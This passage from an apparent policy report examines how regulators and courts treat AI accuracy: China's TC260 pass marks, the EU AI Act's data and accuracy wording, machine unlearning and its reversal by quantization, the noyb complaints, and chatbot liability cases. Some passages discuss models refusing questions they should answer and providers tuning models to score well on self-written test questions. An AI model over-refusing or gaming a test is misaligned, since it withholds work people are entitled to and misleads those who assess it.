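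More data will not settle which topics belong in the test or which opinions count as opposites. Arguments for and against voter ID laws make a fair pair, but "explain why vaccines cause autism" and "explain why vaccines do not cause autism" do not, because the first asks for a falsehood. A model that treats the two vaccine prompts alike fails on truthfulness, and one that treats them differently may look partisan if belief in the claim follows party lines. The order's two principles conflict in such cases. To avoid this, a tester has to decide beforehand which disputes are about values and which have a right answer, and people with different politics will decide differently.

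Results also depend on what kind of slant the tester looks for. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) examined how readily models from companies including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI criticize governments. The board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, found the models significantly less likely to criticize regimes that restrict free expression. A model could score well on a test of slant in American party politics and still have this fault. Equal treatment would also be the wrong standard here, since some governments deserve more criticism than others.

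### The FTC's proposal on suppressed accuracy

The procurement clause binds only companies that sell to the government. In December 2025, on the same day as Vought's memo, Trump signed another executive order that applied the argument about truthful AI to the whole market. It directed the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require companies to alter truthful outputs. The FTC responded with its proposed policy statement of July 2026.

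The FTC argues that consumers who ask an AI system a question expect it to try to answer accurately. If it has been steered away from accuracy for some other purpose without their knowledge, the company has misled them about the product. The FTC distinguishes this from technical error. Without that distinction, every hallucination would be a deceptive practice. Like the order's ban on encoding judgments, the theory depends on what the company did on purpose and whether users could know about it.

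The December order named Colorado's AI law as an example of the problem, arguing that such a law might force models to produce false results. As passed in 2024, the law required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", including unlawful differences in impact between groups, in important decisions such as hiring and lending.

Suppose a lender's model predicts that 10% of applicants in one group and 14% in another will default, and the lender adjusts the scores to narrow the gap in approvals. If the original predictions were right, the adjusted scores are less accurate and may mislead borrowers who don't know about the adjustment. On the FTC's theory, the lender may have deceived its customers by trying to comply with Colorado's law.

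The conflict is narrower than that example suggests. The lender could leave the predictions alone and change the approval rule, which is a decision about whom to lend to, not a statement of fact. Or it could disclose the adjustment, so that any steering isn't hidden. The original predictions may also be wrong. If past lenders wrongly recorded more defaults in one group, correcting for that makes the scores more accurate. The FTC's argument is stronger against a state law that required a chatbot to give false answers to factual questions without disclosing it, but Colorado's duty of reasonable care did not require that.

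A policy statement, even in final form, only sets out how the FTC interprets the law. Courts would decide whether the ban on deception overrides a state's discrimination law, and in each case the FTC would first have to show what the accurate output was. That is easy enough for a date or a tax rate, but if the output predicts whether a person will repay a loan, there may be no accurate answer to suppress when the lender makes its decision.

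## "True and accurate" content and "error-free" data: how China and the EU changed their wording

China and the European Union both proposed absolute requirements for AI content or data, then softened them before adopting the rules. In April 2023, China's internet regulator proposed that content from generative AI "shall be true and accurate". The final rules, issued that July, require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The European Commission proposed in 2021 that the data behind high-risk AI systems be "free of errors and complete". The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires this only "to the best extent possible".

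China set sample sizes and pass marks, mostly for forbidden content, to make its rules testable. The EU instead requires suppliers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate those systems are.

### From "shall be true" to "effective measures"

The key sentence of the Chinese draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), requires generated content to be "true and accurate" and providers to adopt measures to prevent false information. A provider that took every sensible measure would meet the second requirement but still violate the first as soon as its chatbot got a date wrong. Read literally, the first requirement also rules out fiction and pictures of imaginary creatures.

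Other duties in the draft were just as hard to fulfil. Providers had to "be able to ensure" the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. The draft also prohibited them from generating content that discriminated by race, nationality or sex. If a user reported a bad output, the provider had three months to stop the system from generating it again, through retraining or similar methods. Retraining usually makes an output less likely but not impossible, so a provider could seldom prove that it had succeeded.

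The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) replaced most of the draft's wording. Providers must "employ effective measures" to increase the accuracy and reliability of generated content, taking account of the type of service. The duty on training data uses the same phrase. The final version replaced the ban on discriminatory content with a duty to take effective measures against discrimination, and the three-month deadline with a duty to act promptly. It also dropped the draft's fines of up to 100,000 yuan, though regulators can still suspend a service. *China Publishes Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Mark, 2023) describes it as more supportive in tone.

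The word "effective" rules out measures that leave accuracy unchanged, so a careful provider would compare its error rate before and after taking them. But the rules set no required level of accuracy, so a provider that cut its error rate from 20% to 19% could argue that it had complied. The separate question of whether a provider owes a user anything for a wrong answer has already come before a Chinese court.

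China relaxed its general demand for truth, but the final rules still absolutely prohibit content that other laws ban. This covers the content the state most wants to suppress, such as incitement to subvert it. The list includes "fake and harmful information", whereas the draft had banned "false information" without requiring it to be harmful. If the new phrase means that content must be both fake and harmful, a chatbot that gets a football score wrong has not broken the ban.

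### Sample sizes and pass marks

In February 2024, the Chinese standards committee TC260 turned these duties into tests. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003, sets out how providers should assess their services before registering them with the authorities. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, incorporated most of its contents and came into force on November 1, 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but it also supports registration, so providers have a strong reason to follow it.

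The main pass marks are the same in both documents. An item or answer qualifies if it contains none of the safety risks on an official list.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% qualify |
| Training data, with software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% qualify |
| Generated answers, by hand | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% qualify |
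| Generated answers, with software | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% qualify |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard, requires separate samples of training data for text, images, audio and video. Before collecting any data, the provider must also sample each source, such as a website, and reject it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

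The pass mark is higher for software than for people, presumably because software misses bad data that people notice. Suppose 5% of the training data is bad and the software detects a third of it. The software would count 98.3% of the data as acceptable, which is enough to pass. People checking 4,000 items by hand would find about 200 bad ones, 40 more than the standard allows. Using both methods is therefore much better than software alone.

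Chance has a larger effect on whether a model meets the pass marks for answers. If graders accept 900 answers in a random sample of 1,000, the minimum needed to pass, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate is about 88% to 92%. A model with a true rate of 89% would pass about one time in six, while one with a true rate of exactly 90% would fail nearly half the time. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%, the graders would have to accept about 916 answers.

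That interval assumes a very large pool of questions. The provider's question bank may contain as few as 2,000. The sample would then cover half the bank, and the margin of error for the whole bank would shrink to about 1.3 points. But the provider writes the bank, so even an exact failure rate for it would not show how often the model fails on the questions people ask.

The test allows a 10% failure rate for content that Chinese law prohibits outright, perhaps partly because it applies to the model's raw output. Providers must also screen what users type, and they can filter answers before users see them. The test questions concentrate on the listed risks, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower. The legal ban still applies to models that pass, and providers must stop and report any illegal content they discover.

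The two refusal tests complement each other, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first but fail the second. The second test's questions, which the model should answer, must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a provider can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The legal research tools that gave few wrong answers partly because they answered few questions would have done badly on a test like the second.

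TC260-003 still told providers to "thoroughly filter out all illegal and unhealthy information" from training data, but let them pass if 4% of a sample was bad. The national standard resolves this contradiction by requiring providers to filter all the data. They can demonstrate that they have done this, but not that they have removed all the bad content.

### Forbidden content and factual truth

The official list contains 31 risks. Eight are violations of what the standard calls socialist core values, such as harming the national image and inciting separatism. Nine are forms of discrimination. Most of the others are commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement, or violations of people's rights, such as defamation.

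Only two items mention factual accuracy. One of the eight political risks is "false and harmful information". Another item covers content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge or "mainstream perception", but it applies mainly to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information. A chatbot would probably pass even if it placed the Eiffel Tower in Lyon. Graders could also fail a true statement if they thought it harmed the national image.

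These two risks carry even less weight in the scoring. A bank of 2,000 questions must include only 50 on false and harmful information and 20 on gross inaccuracy. About 35 of those 70 would appear in a random sample of 1,000, and the pass mark allows 100 failures. A model could fail all 35 and still pass, because the standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk.

Both documents also contain a general accuracy clause, which requires providers to use technical measures to reduce errors but sets no numerical target. Under the national standard, the assessor checks that the provider's technical documents include such measures but does not test whether they work. The clause in the 2023 rules therefore still requires only effort, which providers must now also document.

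*Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that the standards reflect Chinese leaders' concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also expresses doubt that companies racing to release new models will follow the standards closely.

### "To the best extent possible"

The strictest requirements of the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring or credit scoring and safety components of products such as medical devices. Under Article 10(3) of the Commission's 2021 proposal, the data sets for training, validating and testing these systems "shall be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The proposal set its highest fines, up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, for breaches of Article 10 and for practices it banned.

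No provider of a large system could have met this requirement. A bank that trains a model on past loans never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its records are incomplete however carefully it keeps them. Removing every error is almost as hard. If two qualified radiologists disagree about a scan, someone must first decide which label is wrong. The Act also requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, so the provider would have had to prove that no errors remained.

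The final Article 10(3) asks for data that is "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. The reference to purpose narrows the requirement, because a model that predicts late payments doesn't need complete records of unrelated customer details. But a provider can nearly always do another round of checking, so a strict regulator could argue that it fell short of "the best extent possible". The "reasonable efforts" standard in the final US federal clause gives a supplier a clearer point at which to stop. European courts will probably apply the EU wording with some proportionality, but the text does not specify how much checking is enough.

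Article 15 has only ever required high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The provider must declare that level, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. In a good declaration, the provider of a CV-screening tool might state that the tool agreed with a panel of recruiters on 87% of 5,000 applications for office jobs in Germany, rather than just that it is "87% accurate". From these details, a hospital recruiting nurses in Spain could see that the figure might not apply to its applicants. It could also run the same test on its own applications and compare the results.

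### A later start and missing standards

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring. For AI in regulated products, they start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. One reason the regulation gives is that technical standards were late. Systems already on the market when the requirements start generally do not have to meet them until their design changes significantly, so some buyers will wait much longer for a declared accuracy level.

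The regulation did not change the wording on errors and accuracy, but it softened a different duty. The Act had required companies to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. Under the new text, companies must "take measures to support" that understanding, but they are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level of it.

The EU also took the limits of testing into account when it wrote the regulation's new ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system was not designed to make such images, the ban applies only where they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A safeguard can be adequate if it demonstrably makes such images unlikely enough, so a single image produced by a determined user does not automatically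 put the provider in breach.

Standards are supposed to give the Act's vague words practical meaning. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on topics including data set quality and the accuracy of AI systems. A company that follows a standard the Commission has formally recognized may presume it meets the corresponding legal requirement, as the Council of the EU's *Complying with AI Act requirements* (2025) explains.

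The first deadline for the standards was April 2025. When the work fell behind, CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the final vote on a draft that had passed its public consultation. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they would leave comments from the consultation until the next version. This gets standards out sooner, but the first editions may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

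The first standard to gain legal effect was EN 18286, on quality management, which became applicable on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a company organizes its work and does not set accuracy requirements for its products. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list from July, shows the standards on data sets, on bias and on accuracy in computer vision as still in development, along with an international standard on evaluating the accuracy of language systems.

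Part of the delay arises because AI is unusually hard to standardize. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) attributes this partly to the random element in AI behavior and to AI's dependence on data. A standard can specify the weight a ladder must hold, but the right accuracy for an AI system depends on what the system does and whom it affects.

### Fixed thresholds or declared performance

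China's approach has the advantage of being usable now. An assessor knows how many answers to sample and what result counts as a pass, and two assessors using the same questions should reach similar conclusions. The EU has no comparable method for assessing accuracy and may not have one before its rules apply.

Providers can optimize for a fixed threshold without achieving what the test is meant to ensure. TC260-003 lets providers assess themselves with questions they wrote. The national standard suggests training the model on a bank of risky questions and then retesting it, but does not require different questions for the final assessment. A model that had only learned the test questions could score far above 90% and still fail on unfamiliar wording.

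The standards offer some protection against this. Providers should update their question banks at least monthly, and TC260-003 requires senior managers, including the company's legal representative, to sign a self-assessment. The national standard is also meant for regulators and outside evaluators, who could write new questions to the same specification. That would answer most of the objection, as long as the provider never saw the questions in advance.

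Declared performance levels can vary by product, unlike a single threshold. An accuracy of 90% might be excellent for a tool that predicts which machines need servicing but unacceptable for one that checks whether a patient is allergic to a drug. Customers and regulators can also test whether a declared figure is true.

Letting the supplier choose what to declare weakens this requirement. The supplier can pick the metric on which its product scores best and test on easy cases, as Workado allegedly did when it advertised 98% accuracy for a detector built on academic writing. It could also honestly declare a poor figure and argue that the level is "appropriate". Until a standard or a regulator defines "appropriate" for a given use, the declaration informs buyers but does little to protect the job applicants and borrowers whom the system judges, who don't choose the system and may never see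 its instructions.

Declared performance seems the better basis for a rule about accuracy, because no single threshold could suit every use. But the rule also needs requirements that China has already specified, such as a minimum sample size and a limit on refusals, and test questions that the supplier did not choose.

Neither China nor the EU currently requires an ordinary chatbot to give true answers at a specified rate. China's general accuracy clause sets no minimum, and Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act cover a general-purpose chatbot only if it counts as high-risk, for example because a company offers it for screening job applicants.

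## Erasing a person's data from a trained model

In many AI contracts and privacy policies, suppliers promise to delete personal data on request. If a supplier has trained a model on the data, this can mean deleting stored records, such as chat logs and copies in training sets, blocking outputs that would show the data to users, or removing the data's influence from the weights the model learned in training. A supplier can produce good evidence that it has deleted records or blocked specific outputs. But nobody can yet show that a large model's weights retain no trace of one person's data, unless the supplier retrains the model without that data.

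Lutz and colleagues drafted a clause that requires the supplier to destroy "all copies" of the data. Clauses like this leave open whether the model's weights count as a copy, and European regulators and courts disagree about that.

### Why the weights are hard to clean

A database keeps a customer's birthday in one row, which an engineer can find and delete. An LLM has no such row. During training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the software measures how wrong the prediction was and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. After step *t*, the weights are

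*w*ₜ = *w*ₜ₋₁ − *η* × *g*(*w*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ is the text used at that step, *g* is the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest), and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose a model trains on a page about a woman called Anna at step 1,000. An engineer who had saved the resulting weight adjustment could subtract it from the final weights, but this would not undo the page's effect. Each adjustment depends on the gradient at the current weights, so the page also changed every later adjustment. To find exactly what those would have been without the page, the engineer has to recompute them.

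Other pages may mention Anna's birthday, perhaps with her name misspelled. The engineer cannot confirm the deletion by inspecting the weights, because nobody can reliably read off all the facts they encode. The engineer has to question the model instead, and if its answers don't reveal the birthday, that is evidence only about the kinds of question asked.

### Ways to remove or hide the data

The surest way to erase a person's data is to retrain the model from scratch without them, because data that are not in the new training set cannot influence the new weights. An auditor can search the training record to check that the data were left out, but will miss any mention that nobody thought to look for. Training a leading model takes months and costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so no supplier will retrain for each request. A supplier can realistically leave the data out when it trains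 its next model, then retire the old one.

Sharding reduces the computation needed for retraining. In SISA, a method developed by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, the supplier splits the training data into, say, 20 shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers by vote. To delete one record, the supplier retrains only the model that used it, which takes about a twentieth of the computation and gives the same assurance as full retraining. The reduction is smaller when a person's data are scattered. If 30 pages mention Anna and the supplier assigned them to shards at random, the expected number of affected shards is 20 × (1 − 0.95³⁰), or about 16. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious handicap for an LLM. Sharding suits a bank's fraud detector, which has one file per customer, much better than a chatbot.

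Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights. Typically, the developer trains the model in reverse on the text it should forget, which makes the model less likely to produce that text. The developer also trains the model on ordinary text to keep it useful. The developer can then show that the model no longer answers questions it used to answer, but cannot show that the information is gone.

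In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a response to a German government consultation, law professor Pesch (2025) argues that unlearning is usually possible, though laborious, even if vendors claim otherwise. Pesch also warns that removing some people's data can make the remaining data easier to extract.

An output filter is ordinary software that checks the model's answers and withholds any that contain, for example, a listed name or phone number. A tester can confirm that it blocks an exact phone number every time. It may miss a nickname, a translation or a description that identifies the person without naming them, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter. It may also block answers about everyone else with the same name. To maintain the filter, the supplier has to keep a list of the people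 who asked for their data to be erased.

A supplier can also limit each record's influence in advance. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that including or omitting one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of about e^ε, where the supplier chooses ε. This is one of the few promises about a model's weights that a supplier can prove mathematically, but it still permits some influence. With ε = 1, the factor is 2.7. For a person who appears in ten records, it rises to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is hardly any protection.

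### Recovering what a model had "forgotten"

At ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues showed that quantization can reverse approximate unlearning. Quantization stores each of a model's weights less precisely, and companies often use it to make models cheaper to run. The researchers took models trained on particular news articles and books, applied standard unlearning methods, and then quantized the models. With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose before quantization, and 83% after quantization to four bits per weight.

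The researchers attribute this to how little these methods change the weights. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.42 to 0.41, and quantization then rounds to the nearest tenth. Both values become 0.4, so the change disappears.

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the others, which could not be worked out from the ones used for retraining. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Since the retraining did not supply the other facts, the models must still have contained them after unlearning.

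Both experiments require control of the weights, which users of a hosted chatbot don't have, so unlearning may block outputs well enough for them. But the supplier has the weights and may well quantize the model, so it should test the version it serves to users.

### The noyb complaints

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and companies to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to correction, and Article 17 a right to erasure on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing, with exceptions that include freedom of expression. The accuracy rule therefore combines an absolute requirement with a duty to make reasonable efforts. Two complaints against OpenAI by noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, depend on how these obligations interact.

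The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. The complainant was an unnamed public figure. Fortune (2024) confirmed that he was Max Schrems, noyb's founder. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way to do so. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would also block all other information about him. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what data it held or where they came from.

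The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, was about a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's complaint, the answer described him as a man convicted of murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third, and sentenced to 21 years. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. When he complained, OpenAI sent what noyb calls a template answer.

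OpenAI responded that the case involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb accepts that ChatGPT, which now searches the web when asked about people, has stopped repeating the story. But noyb argues that the GDPR covers data a company holds internally as well as data it shows to users, and that Holmen can't be sure the story is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model.

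Retraining might not settle the matter either. ChatGPT apparently made the story up, so there may never have been a record of it to remove. noyb worries that the conversation could have entered later training data, since OpenAI uses chats for training by default. That is possible, but a model retrained without the chat could still produce a new false story about Holmen, for the same reasons that models make up court cases. Pesch points out that LLMs can produce false statements even about people who do not appear in the training data. Erasure helps with data the model has memorized, but the useful measures against invented statements are web search, filters and training the model to say when it lacks the information.

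noyb asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. OpenAI could delete the stored conversation, but it could not guarantee that every future answer about him would be accurate. noyb also infers from the false answer that OpenAI failed to take every reasonable step. That doesn't follow, because a careful company's model will still make some errors. It is fair to ask OpenAI to show what steps it took, however, since the GDPR puts the burden of demonstrating compliance on the company.

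OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but noyb's lawyers reply that a disclaimer does not remove a legal duty. A task force of European regulators similarly wrote in May 2024 that such warnings are not enough to comply with the accuracy principle. OpenAI has also introduced a form for requesting the removal of personal data, but The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* says the form won't ultimately solve the problem.

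The first question is whether an invented statement about a person is personal data at all. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. By that test, an invented murder conviction with a town, a date and a sentence would surely be personal data.

Neither complaint has produced a published decision. The Austrian regulator tried conciliation, then decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and by January 2025 the case was with a complaint-handling unit at the Irish regulator, as noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records. OpenAI's European office is in Dublin, and companies normally answer to the regulator where they have their main EU establishment. noyb had argued that the Dublin office mainly does sales and makes no real decisions about the model, but the Irish regulator took the lead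 on the Norwegian complaint as well. The case list in noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still showed the Austrian complaint as pending in October 2026, and noyb listed the Norwegian one as pending in late November.

### Does a model contain personal data?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so if a trained model is anonymous, the regulation gives a person no right to have anything erased from the model's weights.

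In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection regulator (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that LLMs store no personal data. The paper's example is the invented name Mia Müller, which a model splits into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these fragments identifies anyone, and the model stores only how they tend to relate. The regulator adds that output matching the training data may be a coincidence, and that extracting real training data takes disproportionate effort. On this view, people can still demand correction or erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of the model itself.

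Individual tokens don't identify anyone, but that is a weak reason to conclude that a model contains no personal data. The individual bits in a file don't identify anyone either, yet the file can contain an address. The relevant test is whether someone can extract the information. Pesch writes that researchers have extracted training data from every relevant pre-trained LLM, and that with chatbots a simple "Who is…" prompt can be enough.

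*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, issued in December 2024 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, requires a regulator to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, two probabilities must be "insignificant" for any person whose data was used in training: that someone could extract the data directly from the model, and that a query would reveal it, even by accident. The regulator must consider all the means people are reasonably likely to use to get the data, so a model that anyone can download needs tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can access.

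The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", and the words "any person" set a very high standard. If a tester tries and fails to extract data about 3,000 people chosen at random from a training set covering 10 million, then by the rule of three up to 0.1% of the people, or 10,000, could still be exposed. The EDPB also cautions that passing a test against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". This uncertainty counts against the supplier, which may fail its duty to demonstrate compliance if it can't document effective measures.

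Hamburg's regulator may have abandoned its view. Pesch reports, citing two independent sources, that it did so explicitly at a court hearing in Cologne in 2025. A consumer group had asked the court to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused on May 23, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). According to a summary by the lawyer Moos (2025), the court took the view that an AI model is not a "data archive". Pesch criticizes the court for relying on unsubstantiated assumptions.

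In November 2025, a Munich court held that the model behind ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, even though it stored them only as probabilities. The German music rights society GEMA had brought the copyright case against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts, and the court found that they were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. The judgment was open to appeal. In the same month, the High Court in London held in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that the weights of an image generator did not store copies of its training pictures.

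Copyright and data protection involve different legal questions, so neither judgment decides whether a model contains personal data. But the Munich and Cologne courts could both be right about the facts, because a model can store most of its training data poorly and still hold some passages word for word, particularly if they appeared many times. That supports the EDPB's case-by-case approach. The argument that a matching output is a coincidence is also stronger for a birthday than for a song, because a model that has no information about a person will guess the right month about one time in twelve.

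### What a supplier can promise

A supplier can promise to delete a person's stored records by a stated date, with a later date for backups, and prove it with deletion logs. It can also promise to exclude those records from any training run that starts after the request, which an auditor can check by searching the training set. The supplier should say how it looks for matching copies, because it can't credibly promise to find every mention of the person on the web.

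For models already in use, a deletion clause can set a maximum rate at which the data reappear. For example, it could require 95% confidence that a deleted phone number will appear in fewer than 0.1% of answers to prompts drawn at random from an agreed set of ways to ask for it. Showing this takes about 3,000 independent prompts without a failure, and software can check the answers. For details that are easy to guess, the tester should ask the same questions about people who were never in the training data and compare the rates. The supplier should repeat the test whenever it updates or quantizes the model.

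If the supplier has published the weights, it can't recall the copies other people have downloaded, and the clause should say so.

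## When a chatbot is wrong: what courts have held

Courts have reached different results when AI systems gave false answers. An airline had to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's false statement about refunds. OpenAI defeated a defamation claim over an invented accusation, and a Chinese developer owed nothing after its chatbot promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong. Two German courts ordered companies to stop making false statements through AI. Most of these rulings come from lower courts, and the German ones are not final.

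The results conflict less than they seem to, because the claimants asked for different things and had suffered very different losses.

### Statements to a company's own customers

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to Air Canada's chatbot, people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but the airline refused a refund.

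In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's wrong answer as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed on that claim, a customer must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that reasonable reliance on the statement caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The chatbot had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal found that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. Moffatt won C$650.88 plus interest and fees.

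The tribunal applied a duty of care with almost no evidence of how much care Air Canada had taken. The airline did not explain how its chatbot worked, so nobody outside the company learned whether it used an LLM or how it had been tested. If an airline had proved thorough testing and a very low error rate, the tribunal would have faced the harder question of whether a careful company must pay for the errors that remain. Low and Hedley (2024) note in an email exchange between academic lawyers, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, that this was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

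In May 2026 a more senior court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, took a similar view in a case about a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot gave its two managing directors specialist titles they did not hold. *When AI chatbots lie, companies are liable* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the clinic shut the chatbot down but did not sign a formal undertaking to stop making the claim, so the court ordered it to stop. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The clinic may appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

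### Statements about other people

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

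In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds that Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, describes as independent. The first was that a reader in Riehl's position, who knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen repeated warnings, could not reasonably take the statement as describing "actual facts". That is the test under Georgia law, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

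Walters also failed to prove fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done that OpenAI had not, and argued instead that releasing a product known to hallucinate was negligent. The court replied that such a rule "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence". As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was false. Finally, he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

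In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman thinks the claim was so weak that little can be learned from the ruling. He adds that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard the court used to judge it. The reasoning about warnings depends heavily on how well informed the one reader was. Someone who had never heard of hallucinations might well have believed the accusation.

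Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that customers cancelled contracts after they read in AI-generated Google search results, and believed, that it had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general, who had never sued it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The company puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge held that Google had tried to move the case out of state court too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The ruling did not address whether the allegations were true.

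A second case against Google has gone further. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue over 22 statements by Google's AI, including invented accusations of rape. Google relied on *Walters* and argued that its warnings meant no reasonable person would believe the output. The judge would not accept this without evidence of what the warnings said, how prominent they were and who had seen them. Starbuck also alleges that he wrote to Google's legal department before the AI made these statements, which could help show that Google knew about the problem.

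The judge had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true, and found only that he might be able to prove his case. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. An LLM normally has no access to records of other people's conversations, so this figure may be another hallucination. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a similar falsehood and then dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

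A Munich regional court ruled against Google on May 28, 2026, in a case about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results (LG München I, 2026). When users typed a publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dubious practices. It had mixed in information about unrelated companies, and none of the linked pages connected them with the publisher.

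Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the links. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement because it contained new wording and evaluations of the material and, above all, claims that appeared in none of the sources. The court said that users' ability to disprove a statement by further research did not excuse it, and that the feature would be much less useful if they had to check every link themselves.

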